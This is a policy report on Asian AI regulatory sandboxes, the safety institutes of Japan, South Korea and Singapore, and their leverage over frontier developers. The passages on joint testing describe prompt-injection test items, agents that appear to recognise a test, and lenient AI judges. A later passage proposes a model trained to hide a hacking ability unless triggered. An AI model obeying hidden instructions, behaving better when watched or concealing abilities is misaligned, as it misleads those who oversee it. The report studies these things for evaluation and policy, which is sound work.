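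The 2026 group had 13 pairs, and several worked on jobs and recruitment. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists SAVOS, a hiring agent from impress.ai that the firm Asenion tested. The job site Jobstreet worked with AIDX on a signal of how well a candidate fits a vacancy. A tester could check such a signal for bias by submitting the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's name or sex, and seeing whether the score changes. Other pairs tested a career guidance assistant and a question-and-answer tool from the Singapore Academy of Law.

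Singapore and Google ran a separate sandbox for AI agents for about four months from August 2025. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*, it covered three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality testing. The social assistance agent that included unnecessary personal details was part of this sandbox. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) describes the results as promising for automation and public services, but notes risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

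### From a risk to a result: summarising medical files

The pilot included a tool for summarising medical reports. A hypothetical example of a hospital using a similar tool, with invented figures, can show how a tester goes from identifying a risk to producing a test result.

The hospital and its tester first decide which failures matter. The foundation's list of considerations for the sandbox includes effects on health and safety, unfair treatment and too little human oversight. For this tool, omissions are probably the most urgent, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, whereas a clumsily worded one wastes a doctor's time.

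Next, the tester has to define "omission" in a way it can count. It removes the patients' names from 2,000 past files and has the tool summarise each file. A summary fails if it leaves out an allergy, a current medicine or a seriously abnormal test result.

Checking 2,000 summaries against their files is slow, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. Suppose doctors also read every file so that testers can find out how far to trust the judge.

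| | Doctors find an omission | Doctors find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports an omission | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| Judge reports none | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The tool's real failure rate is 5% (100 of 2,000 summaries), but the judge flags 8.75% (175), and more than half of those flags are false. The judge also misses 20 summaries with a dangerous omission, so a hospital that corrected only the flagged summaries would leave those patients at risk.

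In practice, the doctors would read a random sample to estimate how often the judge catches a real omission (here 80%) and how often it raises a false alarm (here 5%). The tester could then correct the judge's figure:

(8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%.

This gives the right failure rate, although it doesn't identify the 20 summaries that the judge missed.

The hospital still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. It might be if the doctor always opens the full file as well, but not if the doctor relies on the summary during an emergency. If the hospital isn't satisfied, it could have the software copy allergies and medicines directly from the patient's record, then repeat the test on new files.

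Participants in the pilot found that how much error is acceptable depends heavily on the setting, and that an application can fail in more ways than the model inside it because it also draws on a company's own data and processes. They also needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust," Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation said, as quoted in the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

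### What reached the rulebook

Supporters of sandboxes argue that trials lead to better rules. Some have, although few of the changes so far concern AI.

| Country | Trial or test | Change it contributed to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Electric scooters on campuses | Road Traffic Act | In force since July 2023 |
| Japan | Text messages telling debtors that their debt has changed hands | Act on Strengthening Industrial Competitiveness | Amended |
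| South Korea | Unblurred video for self-driving systems | Privacy law and autonomous vehicle law | Amendments planned in 2025 |
| Singapore | Global AI Assurance Pilot | IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications | Voluntary guidance |
| Singapore | AI agents sandbox with Google | Test examples in IMDA's framework for AI agents | Voluntary guidance |

Japan's two amendments are the clearest examples because the Cabinet Secretariat attributes them to the sandbox. They also show that the sandbox process can lead to binding law, although neither amendment concerned AI.

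The South Korean case is the most relevant to AI law. In September 2025 the government planned to add special provisions for original video to both laws by the end of the year, according to Asia Economy's *Utilization of Original Video Data and Expansion of Demonstration Zones*. The sandbox trials came first and probably helped, but President Lee Jae-myung had also taken up the idea, so the change might have come without them. Neubility needed a new exemption in May 2026, which suggests that the general law had still not changed, at least for delivery robots.

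Singapore moved from test to guidance much faster. IMDA announced the Starter Kit in May 2025, about three months after the pilot began, and drew on the participants' experience. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* also describes plans to build the pilot's findings into the foundation's open-source testing tools. IMDA could move quickly partly because it was writing advice rather than law.

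### Do sandboxes prepare a state for frontier risk?

The best argument that sandboxes help countries prepare for catastrophic AI risk is that they give testers practice, and a country needs skilled testers to examine frontier models. Someone who has spent months trying to trick a bank's chatbot has learned how to write adversarial prompts, measure a failure rate and distrust an automated judge. Prompt injection is also relevant to catastrophic risk, because an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a power company's systems could do great damage that the agent's owner never intended.

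No one has shown how well the skills of Singapore's testers transfer to testing models for dangerous capabilities. To judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard for an expert, and someone who tests AI assistants for airports has no reason to know that. Testing a model's ability to break into networks is closer to their current work, so they would probably adapt to it more easily.

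The pilot's focus on complete applications is a more basic limit. A tester who confirms that an airport assistant discusses only flights learns little about the underlying model, which another company might use without that restriction.

Regulatory sandboxes have a similar limit because officials approve trials that they expect to be safe. Japan requires a firm to protect participants, and approves a plan only if it expects the trial to run "smoothly and reliably". This standard is right for products such as scooters, but a regulator cannot use a small trial to find out what happens when an AI system helps to release a pathogen. It has to test for that ability indirectly, for instance by giving the model harmless tasks that require the same knowledge.

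Both kinds of sandbox also depend on volunteers, so, like voluntary guidelines, they are likely to miss careless companies. Even if the pilot's 17 products had been a random sample and had all passed a test, the failure rate among similar products could still have been as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. Because the sample was not random, the true rate could be even higher. This hardly matters for developing test methods, which was the pilot's purpose, but it would be a serious problem if the aim were to find a dangerous model.

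Sandboxes may give officials the wrong kind of practice. Firms apply to a regulatory sandbox because a rule blocks what they want to do, so officials mostly learn when they can safely relax one. For frontier models, the three governments have almost no rules to relax, and the harder question is when to stop a release. Some Japanese reformers are aware of this. In June 2026, Ochiai, Nakamuro and colleagues, members of the regulatory reform council, called for greater use of sandboxes for AI, but also for new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them.

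### What a sandbox for frontier models would need

A developer would have to provide its model for testing before release, when the results could still change its plans. It would also have to provide a version without the usual refusals. Few developers would be comfortable sending that version abroad, so the state's testers might have to work on the developer's own computers.

A government that tested AI systems for cyberattack skills would need a computing environment that could contain a system trying to get out. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's test of such skills, so a careless government test could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. Singapore's assurance sandbox has not needed these precautions, because the failures it tests for, such as a chatbot making up a refund policy, do not involve attacks on other companies.

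Testers would also need some legal protection, which a regulatory sandbox could help provide. Someone who tests whether a model can break into networks may worry about hacking law, and someone who tests its knowledge of pathogens may have to handle restricted information. Japan already has a way to answer some of these legal questions. In February 2026 a company asked the police agency how the law on unauthorised access applied to a program that identifies cyberattackers, and received an answer within three weeks, according to METI's records.

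Finally, before testing began, the developer and the government would have to agree which results would delay the release or require stronger safeguards. Otherwise, a company could learn that its model gives real help to weapon makers and still release it on schedule.

None of the three governments appears to have proposed a sandbox like this. Japan's plans would mainly speed up approval of AI trials, and South Korea's exemptions mostly help companies obtain data or launch services. Singapore's project with Google comes closest in practice, because it brought a frontier developer together with the Cyber Security Agency for four months. For the project to become a frontier sandbox, Google would have to supply an unreleased model, and the agency would have to test the model's ability to attack a network as well as its ability to fill in a form.

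## What the three AI safety institutes can evaluate

A government that wanted to run a sandbox for frontier models would probably turn first to its AI safety institute. The Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean institutes already test AI systems with partners abroad, and South Korea's has evaluated 42 models. But none appears to have examined a frontier model before its release.

Of the three institutes, Japan AISI describes itself in the most detail, in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026) and its overview, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (July 2026). Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* gives the South Korean institute's purpose. Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

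| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Host | IPA, a state-backed IT agency | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Legal basis | Government strategy | AI Basic Act | Government designation |
| Annual budget | No clear public figure | No clear public figure | No clear public figure |
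| Staff | About 30 in March 2026, including part-timers | At least 30 or so researchers | No clear public figure |
| Planned staff | About double, under the first Basic Plan | No clear public target | No clear public target |
| Computing resources | No clear public figure; test environment still being built | No clear public figure; developing its own test platform | No clear public figure; runs joint tests on Moonshot |
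| Agreements with developers | Memorandum with Anthropic, October 2025 | No formal channel for early access | No known agreement on early access |
| Published tests of a named commercial model | Apparently none | Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 | Apparently none |

The last row relies partly on a count by South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, which Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August. Without budget figures, outsiders can't tell how much computing power or specialist help the institutes could buy for a difficult test.

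### Japan's target of 200 staff

The prime minister has indicated plans to bring Japan's institute close to the size of the British one, at around 200 people, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The first Basic Plan, from December 2025, called for a smaller but immediate increase, to about twice the current staff, according to Japan AISI's summary. Asia News Network's report on the draft, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, gave the same target. Both figures could be right if 200 is a long-term ambition, but the institute's summary mentions only the doubling.

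Japan's institute shows little sign of rapid hiring. On 31 March 2026, three months after the Cabinet adopted the plan, it reported about 30 staff. Doubling that would bring it to about 60, roughly the size it gives for the American institute and the EU's AI Office. The British institute had about 200. The July overview gives no staff number, so it is unclear whether Japan's institute has grown since March.

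Japan's institute has trouble recruiting because AI specialists are scarce everywhere and civil service rules limit what it can offer them. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Holdings.

Its structure causes further difficulty. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part, and the institute calls itself a "virtual organization". It says that it must work under several information policies and that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. This arrangement could be a problem for frontier testing, since a developer lending an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could see it.

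The institute seems to have reorganised since its March report, which lists six teams, including one for standards and one for promoting the use of AI safety methods. The July overview shows three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

Less is known about staffing in the other two countries. About 30 researchers from South Korea's institute attended a workshop in January 2026, so it has at least that many. When the institute opened, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that it was short of staff for international work and linked the shortage to its position inside ETRI. The institute leads a consortium that began with 24 South Korean companies, universities and other bodies, whose experts may make up for some of the shortage.

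### What their mandates leave out

None of the three institutes has a known power to demand a model from a developer or to block its release. According to JD Supra, Japan's institute issues no fines or approvals. At the launch of South Korea's institute, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told companies, "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency", and promised that it would not obstruct their expansion abroad. If one of these institutes found a dangerous model, it would have to persuade the developer to act or pass the finding to a ministry or regulator.

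South Korea's institute has the clearest mandate on catastrophic risk. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that a country should manage at the national level. One is a model that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* page lists responding to national security risks among the institute's tasks.

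The same institute also aims to make South Korean AI companies more competitive and help them expand globally. Safety evaluation often supports these aims, because a foreign customer may want evidence that a Korean model is safe. It could conflict with them if the institute found a serious fault in a national champion's model just before an important launch.

Japan's institute works on a much wider range of subjects. It supports the government with research and standards, brings together Japanese companies and researchers who work on AI safety, and cooperates with institutes abroad. Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and it considers physical, psychological and economic harms. This is broad enough to include a pandemic or a large cyberattack. But the institute's 30 people also write guides on data quality, advise companies on appointing a chief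 AI officer and help draft international standards, which leaves less time for either danger.

Singapore's institute is part of a university rather than the regulator, IMDA. It can therefore do research and run tests, but its findings would put legal pressure on a company only if a regulator acted on them.

### What the Second Basic Plan asks of Japan's institute

The Japanese Cabinet gave the institute a more ambitious job in July 2026. In the second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office calls for "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter events that threaten national security. The institute is also to collect information on how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and evaluate their abilities.

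To do this, the government intends to recruit more people with technical expertise and prepare a proper testing environment. The plan's governance section gives no staff number or deadline, so it is less specific on hiring than the first plan.

The plan also calls for a mechanism to connect the institute's results to the rules, guidelines and daily work of ministries. For example, if the institute found that an AI agent could break into a type of software that many hospitals use, the health ministry might tell hospitals to install a patch and then revise its own security guidance. Nothing currently obliges the ministry to respond, and the plan says only that results should be "appropriately connected" to its work.

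Japan would need models to test, and a draft of the plan proposed closer links with developers and foreign agencies to give the institute access to the latest ones, Asia Today reported in June. The government also intended to urge IT companies to fix weaknesses that the tests revealed. The version the Cabinet approved also relies on cooperation with foreign agencies and developers to expand the institute's abilities, according to The Nation Thailand.

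The plan does not make clear whether "proactive" means testing a model before release or soon afterwards, without waiting for an incident. In March, the institute still described in-house evaluation as a future aim, which would begin with an environment where a third party could test AI and then move on to the misuse of frontier models.

### Japan's guides and testing tool

So far, Japan's institute has mainly helped companies test their own systems. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* explains what a developer or provider should check, and its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* outlines red-teaming methods. The institute revised both in March 2025. It added material on multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, to the evaluation guide. The red-teaming guide now includes detailed procedures and sample reports from a trial on a prototype.

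Companies had trouble turning this advice into tests. A firm that wanted to check a chatbot for privacy leaks, for example, still had to write the questions and decide how to score the answers. So in September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool that companies can adapt, along with its source code and a set of test data. The next month, about ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements.

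More than 30 organisations have joined other groups working on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment, which means checking a system against a standard. In January 2026, the institute also published a guide to responding to AI incidents. The guide is based on the assumption that some incidents will happen, and is mainly about limiting the damage.

Like Singapore's Starter Kit, this work makes testing cheaper for ordinary firms. It also gives the institute's staff some relevant practice, but it does little to reveal dangerous abilities in the underlying models.

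### A joint test of AI agents

The institutes have done their most detailed published work through an international network. Its ten members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. It first met in November 2024, and in December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

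In February 2025, Singapore and Japan announced a report on the network's second joint exercise, which used conversations. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* describes the report's subject as the safety of language models in a variety of languages. The third exercise tested AI agents, and nine members took part, including all three Asian institutes but not the American one.

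*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave 156 tasks to each of two unnamed models, in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was larger than Model B, and its developer had not released its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Model B's weights were public.

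Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, the toolkit its regulators offer to companies. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as a mock email program, so that a failure harmed nobody. Testers scored the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer.

| Type of task | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Retrieve another person's chat history | Refuse outright | Do some or all of it |
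| Harmless request with a hidden attack | Read a file that contains an instruction to send out private data | Ignore or refuse the hidden instruction | Obey it, or refuse the harmless request |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | Post messages from a file, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password or ask the user | Post the password, refuse, or fail to complete the task |

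Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversations reached about 99%. That exercise used different models and topics, so the gap is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the idea that an agent is harder to make safe than a chatbot.

These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent that could not work out how to post a message failed the third type of task, even though it did no harm. Technical failures like this occurred in around 30% of the harmless tasks in English. A more capable agent might therefore pass more tasks without being any more careful, or carry out harmful requests that a less capable one would fail to complete.

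The sample was also small. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way, if the tasks were independent. The testers ran each model only once in each language. Many of the differences between languages could therefore be chance, translation errors or differences between the people marking the answers. Model A did best in English overall, but Model B did not, and there was no consistent pattern across the types of task.

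Some agents also appeared to notice they were being tested. One task asked for a fake identity and an application for an American social security number. A model completed it, then wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, such awareness appeared in at least two of Model A's tasks and five of Model B's. This would be a serious problem in a test for catastrophic risk, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use.

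### Who marks the answers

Two other language models also marked the agents' work, and the institutes compared their verdicts with those of human markers. Depending on the language, one model's verdicts differed from the human markers' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The judges were usually too lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge recognised that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded its response as an outright refusal.

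Institutes from several countries were most useful here because native speakers marked the answers and corrected translations, including those of software tools. For example, if a translated task changed a person's name but the tool still used the original, the agent could fail because of the mismatch. An institute in London could hire speakers of all nine languages, but each member of the network contributed people who already knew the language and the country.

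South Korea's institute ran an extra experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It tested Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant change in the model's safety. It also compared six other models and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks. The testers could not explain the exception and suspected that an automated judge might have marked some answers wrongly.

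### The hacking tests

The British institute led the cybersecurity part of the exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, using two openly available models, E and F. Seah and colleagues list South Korea, Kenya and Canada as helping with the analysis, but do not mention Japan or Singapore in this part. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does name Japan as a leader of the whole exercise.

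The agents had to solve security puzzles by finding a weakness in a computer system that led to a hidden piece of text. The puzzles came from two sets, Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 much easier ones. Each model tried every task ten times, and the testers then varied one setting at a time to see what affected the result.

The choice of puzzles had the largest effect. Changing the instructions, removing one of the agent's tools or allowing more tokens made no significant difference. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the allowance barely helped because the model kept pursuing approaches that did not work.

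Repeating the tests was more important. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, a tester who runs it once will probably record a failure. But an attacker may need only one success, and the chance of at least one in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Lessons like these would transfer to tests of frontier models, but the results would not, because anyone could already download both models and the institutes were mainly studying how to test. Members with little experience learned from the British institute at low cost. That is a good reason for a small institute to join, but it does not show that the institute could test a more capable model on its own.

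### South Korea's own evaluations

South Korea's institute has tested 42 models, far more than its published work suggests. Money Today reports that the models came from South Korean and foreign developers and that some of the tests covered offensive cyber abilities. MSIT confirmed that none of the tests took place before a model's release.

In December 2025, the South Korean government published its first result, for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The model scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both rivals dated from 2024 and were weak by then, so the result showed little about how a Korean model compared with the frontier. The test was still a sensible first exercise for the institute and gave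 Kakao some good publicity.

MSIT argues that South Korea leads in publishing tests of commercial models. It told Money Today that Japan, Singapore and several other governments had published none, and that Britain had carried out only two projects, jointly with the United States. The British figure looks too low, since the same article describes another British report, on an OpenAI model. The number of publications is also a poor measure of skill, because a government may learn more from one hard test of a frontier model than from dozens of easy ones.

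Korea AISI has started to work on weapons risks. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with eleven Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the American AI institute. The institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes sessions on how AI could help people misuse biology and on how to organise red-teaming. The Korean researchers presented work on automatically generating test questions about these weapons and on testing agents in isolated environments.

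The exchange matters because the institute could not easily hire its own weapons specialists, while the two American laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, have them. The visitors also held discussions at South Korea's defence research agency. However, the exchange was about methods, and the institute did not report testing any named model.

### Singapore's role and the Singapore Consensus

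In the joint exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests, extracted the results and wrote the instructions for markers in other countries. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the work as a step towards a shared method for testing frontier models in many languages at scale.

Singapore also brings testers together through an international red-teaming challenge. Japan's institute takes part regularly, and it invited Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round to learn from the other teams. These events spread skills among people who would otherwise rarely meet, but a short contest cannot replace months of work on one model.

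Its best-known contribution to research on frontier risk is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, drew it up after a conference in Singapore in April 2025. Staff from leading AI developers took part. The document divides the research into three areas:

- assessing risks, including dangerous abilities and loss of control
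- building AI systems that behave as their designers intend
- monitoring and controlling systems after deployment, and helping society withstand failures

The first area covers most of what the three institutes lack. It includes better ways to measure dangerous abilities, and secure arrangements for outsiders to test a model without stealing it or leaking what they learn.

The Consensus deliberately focuses on topics where rivals share an interest, such as avoiding a system that nobody can control. This focus probably helped people from competing countries and companies agree. It also limited the document to research, so the Consensus does not commit any company to provide a model for testing or any government to pay for a test.

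### Tests before release

Public evidence of the three institutes' work on catastrophic risk comes to very little:

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No known test of a frontier model | A task under the second Basic Plan, with no known results | No known test of a frontier model |
| South Korea | Research on methods with American specialists | Tests of released models, according to MSIT | Part of the institute's mandate, with no known results |
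| Singapore | No known test of a frontier model | Hidden attacks on agents in the joint exercise | No known test of a frontier model |

South Korea is the only one of the three countries where officials have confirmed that no testing took place before release. Japan and Singapore may have tested a model confidentially, but neither has said that it did. South Korea also has no legal or institutional channel for developers to submit models early, according to Money Today, and MSIT did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would create one. Such a channel would not require compulsory access, since a developer could lend a model by agreement.

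Japan has the most promising agreement, a memorandum of cooperation that its institute signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute's annual report describes the memorandum's purpose as cooperation on a trusted AI ecosystem and mentions no test of an unreleased model. Five months after signing, the institute still wrote that Japan needed to explore working with companies on safety assessments, which suggests that regular access had not yet begun.

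OpenAI let the British institute test a new model before release on a simulated corporate network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. With that information, a government can warn banks and power companies before attackers have the model.

### Useful partner or dependent one?

A small institute can still contribute to a test of that kind by running more attempts. Two successes in ten attempts is weak evidence because the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence. If the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore each ran ten more attempts and each had two successes, the combined result would be eight in forty, and the range would narrow to about 9% to 36%. The institutes would not need to design a new test, but they would need access to the model.

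The institutes can also help their governments understand results from abroad. South Korea's ministry has to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to fall under Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. An institute that has tested 42 models can tell officials whether a developer's safety report describes rigorous work. A Japanese specialist who reads a British report on hacking can work out which systems in Japan are exposed.

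An institute without early access has to wait for what others choose to share. The British or American government might withhold a result for security reasons, or a developer might forbid that government to share it. Foreign testers may also have no reason to check software that only Korean hospitals use.

How much the delay matters depends on the model and the danger. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, testers who find a fault a week after release can still get the developer to add safeguards, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A late warning is also more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because companies can repair their systems.

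The favourable reading is therefore strongest for cyber defence, where Japan is concentrating its efforts. For biological weapons and loss of control, the three institutes depend heavily on foreign testers. South Korea's institute has done the most to reduce that dependence, by working with American weapons specialists, but it has not yet shown that it can find such dangers in a model on its own.

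### How to measure what they can do

MSIT could easily answer part of the question by publishing a list of the 42 models that gives each one's release date, the date testing began, the abilities tested and any change the developer made as a result. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. If the list showed that developers had fixed several faults because of the institute's findings, testing after release would look much more valuable than it does now.

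Japan could report how many of its institute's staff work full-time on evaluation and how many specialise in biology or cybersecurity. A rise from 30 to 60 people would add little capacity for frontier testing if most of the new staff wrote guides.

A direct test of the institutes' skill would be more convincing. A developer could train a model to hide a particular hacking ability unless a request was phrased in a certain way, and lend it to all three Asian institutes and the British one. The testers would know that the model might be hiding an ability, but not which one. If the smaller institutes found it about as often as the British did, their main problem would be access to models. If they missed it, they would need more specialists before early access would be enough.

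## What leverage these states have over foreign developers

An AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access, and every frontier developer is abroad. To get early access or have a model changed, Japan, Singapore and South Korea need something that a developer wants or is afraid of losing. They have more leverage than one might expect, especially in computer hardware, but have used very little of it for AI safety.

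### Domestic models and the distance to the frontier

South Korea and Japan also fund domestic models. In 2025 South Korea's science ministry, MSIT, chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, for a state-backed contest to build a Korean foundation model, a general model that companies can adapt for many products. MSIT dropped two teams in January 2026, including Naver's, which had used a component from a Chinese model. Japan's economy ministry, METI, has subsidised computing power for local developers since 2024.

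SK Telecom's model from that contest, A.X K1, gives an idea of the distance to the frontier. It has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion of them for each token, and the company trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is therefore

6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is a fiftieth of South Korea's frontier threshold and about 1/250 of the outside estimate for Grok 4. Later Korean models may have used more.

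South Korea could soon have the chips to narrow this gap. According to a November 2026 headline in ZDNet Korea, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that 260,000 AI processors will arrive as planned. Linked together, with each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven days. But the government and several companies will share the chips. Nvidia, an American company, is the supplier, so even a Korean frontier model would depend on American goodwill.

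Japan's government plans to declare that it wants to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China. Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the goal will appear in revised national security documents, along with heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI. This changes little for now, because third place could still be far behind second and the planned investment is more in vehicles and robots than in large general models. The documents will also include the goal of gaining a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries, which matters more for leverage.

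Domestic models improve a government's bargaining position somewhat. If OpenAI left South Korea, a retailer could move its customer service chatbot to LG's model, but a bank that used a frontier model to look for weaknesses in its software would have no good Korean replacement.

### Market access

A government can bar a company from selling its AI unless the company meets conditions. South Korea has already put this kind of pressure on a foreign developer, though over privacy. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and stopped sending users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance. The regulator was backed by a binding privacy law, and the changes did not make the model less dangerous.

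How much a government can demand depends on what its market is worth. Suppose a developer has revenue of US$20 billion a year and earns 2% of it, or US$400 million, in South Korea. If the government asked for an incident reporting system that cost US$5 million a year, the developer would almost certainly pay. But if it asked the developer to delay a new model everywhere, and the model would earn US$1 billion a month, a one-month delay would cost more than two years of Korean revenue, and the developer would do better to leave the Korean market.

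A foreign developer could release its model everywhere except South Korea, but this would not protect anyone in Seoul from an attacker using the model in another country.

The developer has more to lose by refusing if several countries make the same demand. If Japan, Singapore and South Korea together supplied 8% of its revenue, refusal would put US$1.6 billion a year at risk, and a month's delay would cost less.

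### The Korean representative rule

The AI Basic Act already makes one demand of this kind. A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any of three thresholds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026):

- global annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$681 million)
- sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.8 million)
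- at least one million daily users in South Korea

OpenAI and Google met the criteria when the Act took effect.

The representative submits to MSIT the results required under the frontier safety duty and deals with the ministry on high-impact AI, so officials know whom to contact and where to send an order. But a company that appoints nobody risks only the Act's small fine, and only after the grace period. No model is known to fall under the frontier duty, so representatives have no results to submit. MSIT does not appear to have used a representative to get any developer to change a model.

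### Governments and banks as customers

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Japan plans a system for 180,000 government employees. At an assumed price of US$30 per person a month, that would be worth about US$65 million a year, or 0.3% of the example developer's revenue. A developer might care more about being able to say that the Japanese government trusts its product.

Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told parliament that the government considers what an AI agent can access, what it may do and what could go wrong before using it in the public service. These checks protect the agencies but impose no obligations on the developer. A purchasing contract could require the developer to report serious incidents anywhere in its operations, including during training. None of the three governments appears to have published such a clause.

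Regulated companies could ask for the same terms. A bank that has to answer for an AI agent's mistakes will want to hear about the agent's faults early. Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, already holds banks accountable for AI they buy, and its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said on 18 November that this would apply to agents that carry out transactions. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he wants agents to operate "within defined authority and limits".

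If the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) told banks to buy AI only from developers that promised to report any break-in by their models within 24 hours, a developer would have to make the promise or lose Singapore's whole banking sector as a customer. The promise could apply to research models as well as products, so it would cover incidents that deployment rules miss. MAS has not publicly made such a demand.

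Singapore has so far put more pressure on the organisations that need protecting than on foreign developers. CNA reports that the Cyber Security Agency has tightened its requirements for operators of critical systems, and that the government is studying whether existing channels for reporting cyber incidents could also identify those involving AI.

### Data centres

Developers need places to run their models, and the host country controls the land, power supply and permits. Singapore approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 and has allocated capacity selectively since. The government could favour operators whose customers share safety information. Prime Minister Wong said in November that officials know how advanced chips are used in the country's data centres (HeadTopics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Malaysia's trade minister said the same month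 that the country intends to make data centres disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

However, Singapore hosts too little computing power to give it much leverage over frontier developers. According to 2025 figures cited by HeadTopics, it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. A developer that could not get data-centre space in Singapore would rent it elsewhere.

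South Korea may gain more leverage from hosting data centres. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK that covered both data centres in Korea and memory chips.

### Memory chips, materials and equipment

South Korea and Japan are hardest to replace as suppliers of hardware. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reach it quickly. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of this memory. Japanese companies supply most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers use to print circuits. Tokyo Electron makes almost all the machines that coat the most advanced chips with photoresist.

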